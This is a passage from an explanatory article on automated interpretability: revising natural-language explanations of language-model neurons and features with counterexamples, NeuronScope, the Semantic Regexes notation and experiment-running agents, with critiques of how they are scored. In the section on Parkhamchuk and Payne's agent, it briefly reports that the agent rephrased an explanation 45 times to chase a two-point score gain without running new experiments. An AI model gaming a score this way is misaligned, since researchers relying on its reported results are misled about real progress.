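The last row comes from a second set of sentences, written after the wording was final, that includes words missing from the first set, such as "several" and "few". Its F1 of 0.74 is the figure to report. The 0.87 from the first set is too favorable because the tester chose the wording to fit those sentences.

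If most of the new failures involve "few", the tester may want to revise the explanation again. The second set of sentences has then been used for revision, so the new explanation needs a third set to test it. It is easiest to write all the sentences at the start and set some aside, with different concept words in each part, because otherwise the final test may only repeat "many" and "some" in new sentences.

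### OpenAI's revision with counterexamples

OpenAI tried an automatic version of this in 2023. GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples to an explanation, the team obtained the neuron's activations on them, and GPT-4 revised the explanation using the results. In its announcement, OpenAI says this raised the scores but gives no figure.

Unlike the original explainer, the procedure uses texts chosen because they might prove the explanation wrong. GPT-4 could test the explanation "year 2000 and 2001" with a sentence containing "2001" and find that the neuron does not activate. But GPT-4 is as unlikely as a human tester to guess that a color neuron also responds to an unrelated concept such as "Hawaii", so this kind of revision should work better for explanations that are slightly off than for polysemantic neurons. Adding activating strings from a corpus search would help with polysemantic neurons.

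A revised explanation can also raise the simulation score without improving results on insertion and removal tests, if it fits the scoring excerpts better but not new text. The reverse can happen too. If none of the excerpts contains "2001", correcting "year 2000 and 2001" to "2000" would leave the score unchanged, but the explanation would make fewer Type I errors on new sentences. Showing an improvement would require testing both wordings on the same new sentences.

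### NeuronScope: splitting the description

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, start from the assumption that a neuron may need several descriptions. Their system works in four stages:

1. GPT-4o reads texts that strongly activate the neuron and writes broad explanations that keep every plausible cue.
2. GPT-4o splits these into sentences that each state one condition for activation.
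3. A clustering program groups sentences with similar meanings and picks the most central one from each group.
4. GPT-4o rewrites each chosen description in up to five rounds. Every round produces eight candidates, and the system keeps the one with the highest simulation score.

The simulator is a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained for this task. Liu and colleagues tested the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three models. They compared the final descriptions with those from the third stage. The table shows their results averaged over the layers.

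| Model | Descriptions per neuron | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.9 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.4 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

The score rose in all 12 layers, by 0.05 to 0.10. But the rewritten description is the best of up to 40 candidates, while the earlier one was a single attempt. If 40 descriptions were equally good and chance errors in their scores had a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest score would beat the average by about 0.11. Descriptions of the same neuron scored on the same texts tend to share their errors, so the real effect of selection is probably smaller. Liu and colleagues also found that scores climbed in the early rounds and leveled off after about five, but the best score so far would follow that pattern even if the candidates didn't improve. They scored candidates on text withheld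 from the explainer, but they don't describe using a separate set of texts for the final comparison.

The rewriting also differs from OpenAI's because the fourth-stage prompt gives GPT-4o earlier descriptions and their scores, but not the texts on which those descriptions failed. The prompt therefore shows that one wording scored 0.41 and another 0.46, but not why.

A complete example, neuron 8893 in layer 5 of Llama, shows what can go wrong in a split. One of the three broad explanations was about calculation, with words like "Calculate" and "Compute". It was still there after the second stage, as two separate sentences, but none of the six final descriptions mentions calculation. Two of the six are about the start of a comment in program code and largely overlap. Another mentions double curly braces that are empty or oddly placed. These are probably the marks that the system puts around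 activating tokens before it shows a text to GPT-4o, since they surround "Select" in another printed example. If so, the description is partly about the highlighting, and an insertion test with real braces would expose the mistake.

For another neuron, an older method gave one description, "names of specific U.S. cities", with examples such as Corvallis, Stillwater and Rolla. NeuronScope gives three: the token "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and towns anywhere in the world. Each description includes the one before it, so the three together cover nothing beyond the third. Inserting "Osaka" and "Lyon" would quickly test whether the third is too broad.

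### Explanations in a structured language

Vague wording makes an explanation harder to revise, because nobody can tell whether a new phrase is narrower than the old one. Huang and colleagues considered restricting explainers to a clearer fragment of English. But they objected, in a passage Atkinson and Feucht quote, that readers would need special training to interpret it, so an existing formalism such as a programming language might work better.

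In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) designed a language somewhere in between. They surveyed thousands of features on Neuronpedia and added a new element to the language whenever a recurring pattern required one. The language is named after regular expressions, but it can also refer to meanings.

| Element | What it matches | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `[:symbol color:]` | The exact string | "color" |
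| `[:lexeme color:]` | Grammatical forms of the word | "colors", "coloring" |
| `[:field color:]` | Members of the category | "red", "blue" |
| Context | A pattern only within a given topic | "Green" in "Green Party", but not in "green apple" |
| Sequence, alternatives and optional parts | Combinations of the above | "black and white", "green or yellow" |

In this notation, correcting an explanation means making a visible edit to it. Changing a field to a lexeme or a symbol, or adding a context, narrows the explanation, while a vertical bar adds an alternative. The explanation for the neuron that seems to need "on" before a day or a platform would become `[:symbol on:]([:field day of the week:]|[:field internet platform:])`.

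Boggust and colleagues compared these structured descriptions with ordinary prose on 100 features per layer from three sparse autoencoders, one for GPT-2 Small and two for Gemma-2-2B. GPT-4o-mini wrote and evaluated all the descriptions. On clarity, the measure that uses generated texts, the structured descriptions were statistically no worse than prose for all three autoencoders. On the measures that use existing texts, Boggust and colleagues showed this only in some cases, such as judging whether a whole excerpt activates a GPT-2 Small feature.

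The structured descriptions had higher clarity than descriptions in OpenAI's format, but the explainer was given ten activating examples for the structured descriptions and only five for OpenAI's, so the language may not account for all of the difference. The structured descriptions were also shorter, with a median of 41 characters, compared with 55 in OpenAI's format and 139 for a more recent kind of prose description. As for the worry about training, Boggust and colleagues report that the notation helped participants in a user study form accurate ideas of what features do.

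The notation removes only part of the vagueness. A program can check a symbol, and a dictionary is nearly enough to check a lexeme. But someone still has to decide what belongs to a field. Whether mozzarella belongs to `[:field pizza:]` is as unclear as whether it belongs to "pizza and related food items".

### Agents that run their own experiments

OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it ultimately wanted models to form, test and revise hypotheses as a researcher would. Several groups have since built agents to do this, using language models that can call software tools and decide what to do next.

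*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that writes 12 texts that should activate a feature and 12 matched controls for each hypothesis. It runs the texts through the model, compares the hypotheses on seven measures and revises the wording where the results are weakest. One feature of Gemma-2 had the label "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". After revision, all the leading hypotheses specified that the text was in informal French, a condition missing from the label. Another feature had two competing descriptions, one about code and equations and one about medical research, and the agent flagged the feature as polysemantic instead of choosing between them.

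A revised explanation ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. The French example is better evidence of improvement than these percentages, because a revision could often rank first by chance. The agent could make up to four revisions. If the original and all four revisions were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time. With fewer revisions, that probability would be lower.

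Parkhamchuk and Payne, in a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compared their own agent with Delphi, a widely used program that writes an explanation from activating examples and scores it, but does not go on to revise it. They had judged 19 of 50 Delphi explanations inadequate, so there was room for improvement. Their agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could generate texts that should activate the feature, texts that should not, contrast pairs, and difficult cases meant to break its current hypothesis. Interpretability researchers also wrote explanations with similar tools. On 27 features of Gemma-2-2B, the average scores were:

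| Source of the explanation | Can a judge pick the activating sentences? | Can a judge pick the activating tokens? | Overall, with a third measure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 83.8% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 81.6% |
| Human researchers | 58.0% | 58.9% | 67.6% |

Delphi and the agent each had the best score on 13 features. The agent's experiments therefore brought no measurable gain, and they cost \$0.39 to \$1.70 per feature. At those prices, running the agent on every neuron of GPT-2 XL would cost about \$120,000 to \$520,000.

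The agent is partly to blame. It forgot early findings during long runs and sometimes revised a correct explanation into a worse one. On one feature, it tried to gain two percentage points by rephrasing the explanation 45 times without running another experiment.

But at least one result is hard to explain unless the scoring is at fault. Delphi's explanation of one feature, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on picking the activating sentences. The human explanation, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. Every sentence that fits Delphi's explanation also fits the human one. If the judge applied both correctly, their scores could differ only because of sentences with the two extra phrases, which are too rare in ordinary text to account for a gap of 38 points. More likely, the longer wording led the judge, which was also Claude Haiku 4.5, to make errors.

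Parkhamchuk and Payne suspect that the features themselves limit how well any explanation can score. The best score from any method averaged 91.6% for features that respond mostly to a single token and 76.7% for the most diffuse ones, though each group had only five features. Diffuse features may have no clean explanation, or their accurate explanations may be long and the judge may apply them badly. Either problem would lower the scores in the same way, so the scores can't distinguish between them.

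MAIA, an earlier agent for image models, came with an evaluation that relies less on the judge. Atkinson and Feucht describe how it compared three rival explanations of a unit. For each explanation, a fresh copy of GPT-4 wrote seven prompts for images that should activate the unit and seven for unrelated images. Another copy then chose, from all 42 prompts, the seven that best fitted each explanation and the seven that fitted it least, and the researchers measured the unit's activations on the resulting images. Because the prompts were pooled, each explanation was also tested against examples written for its rivals. For "so far", the same design would put "thus far" and "to date" into the test sentences, and the feature's activations would show whether the longer explanation is right.
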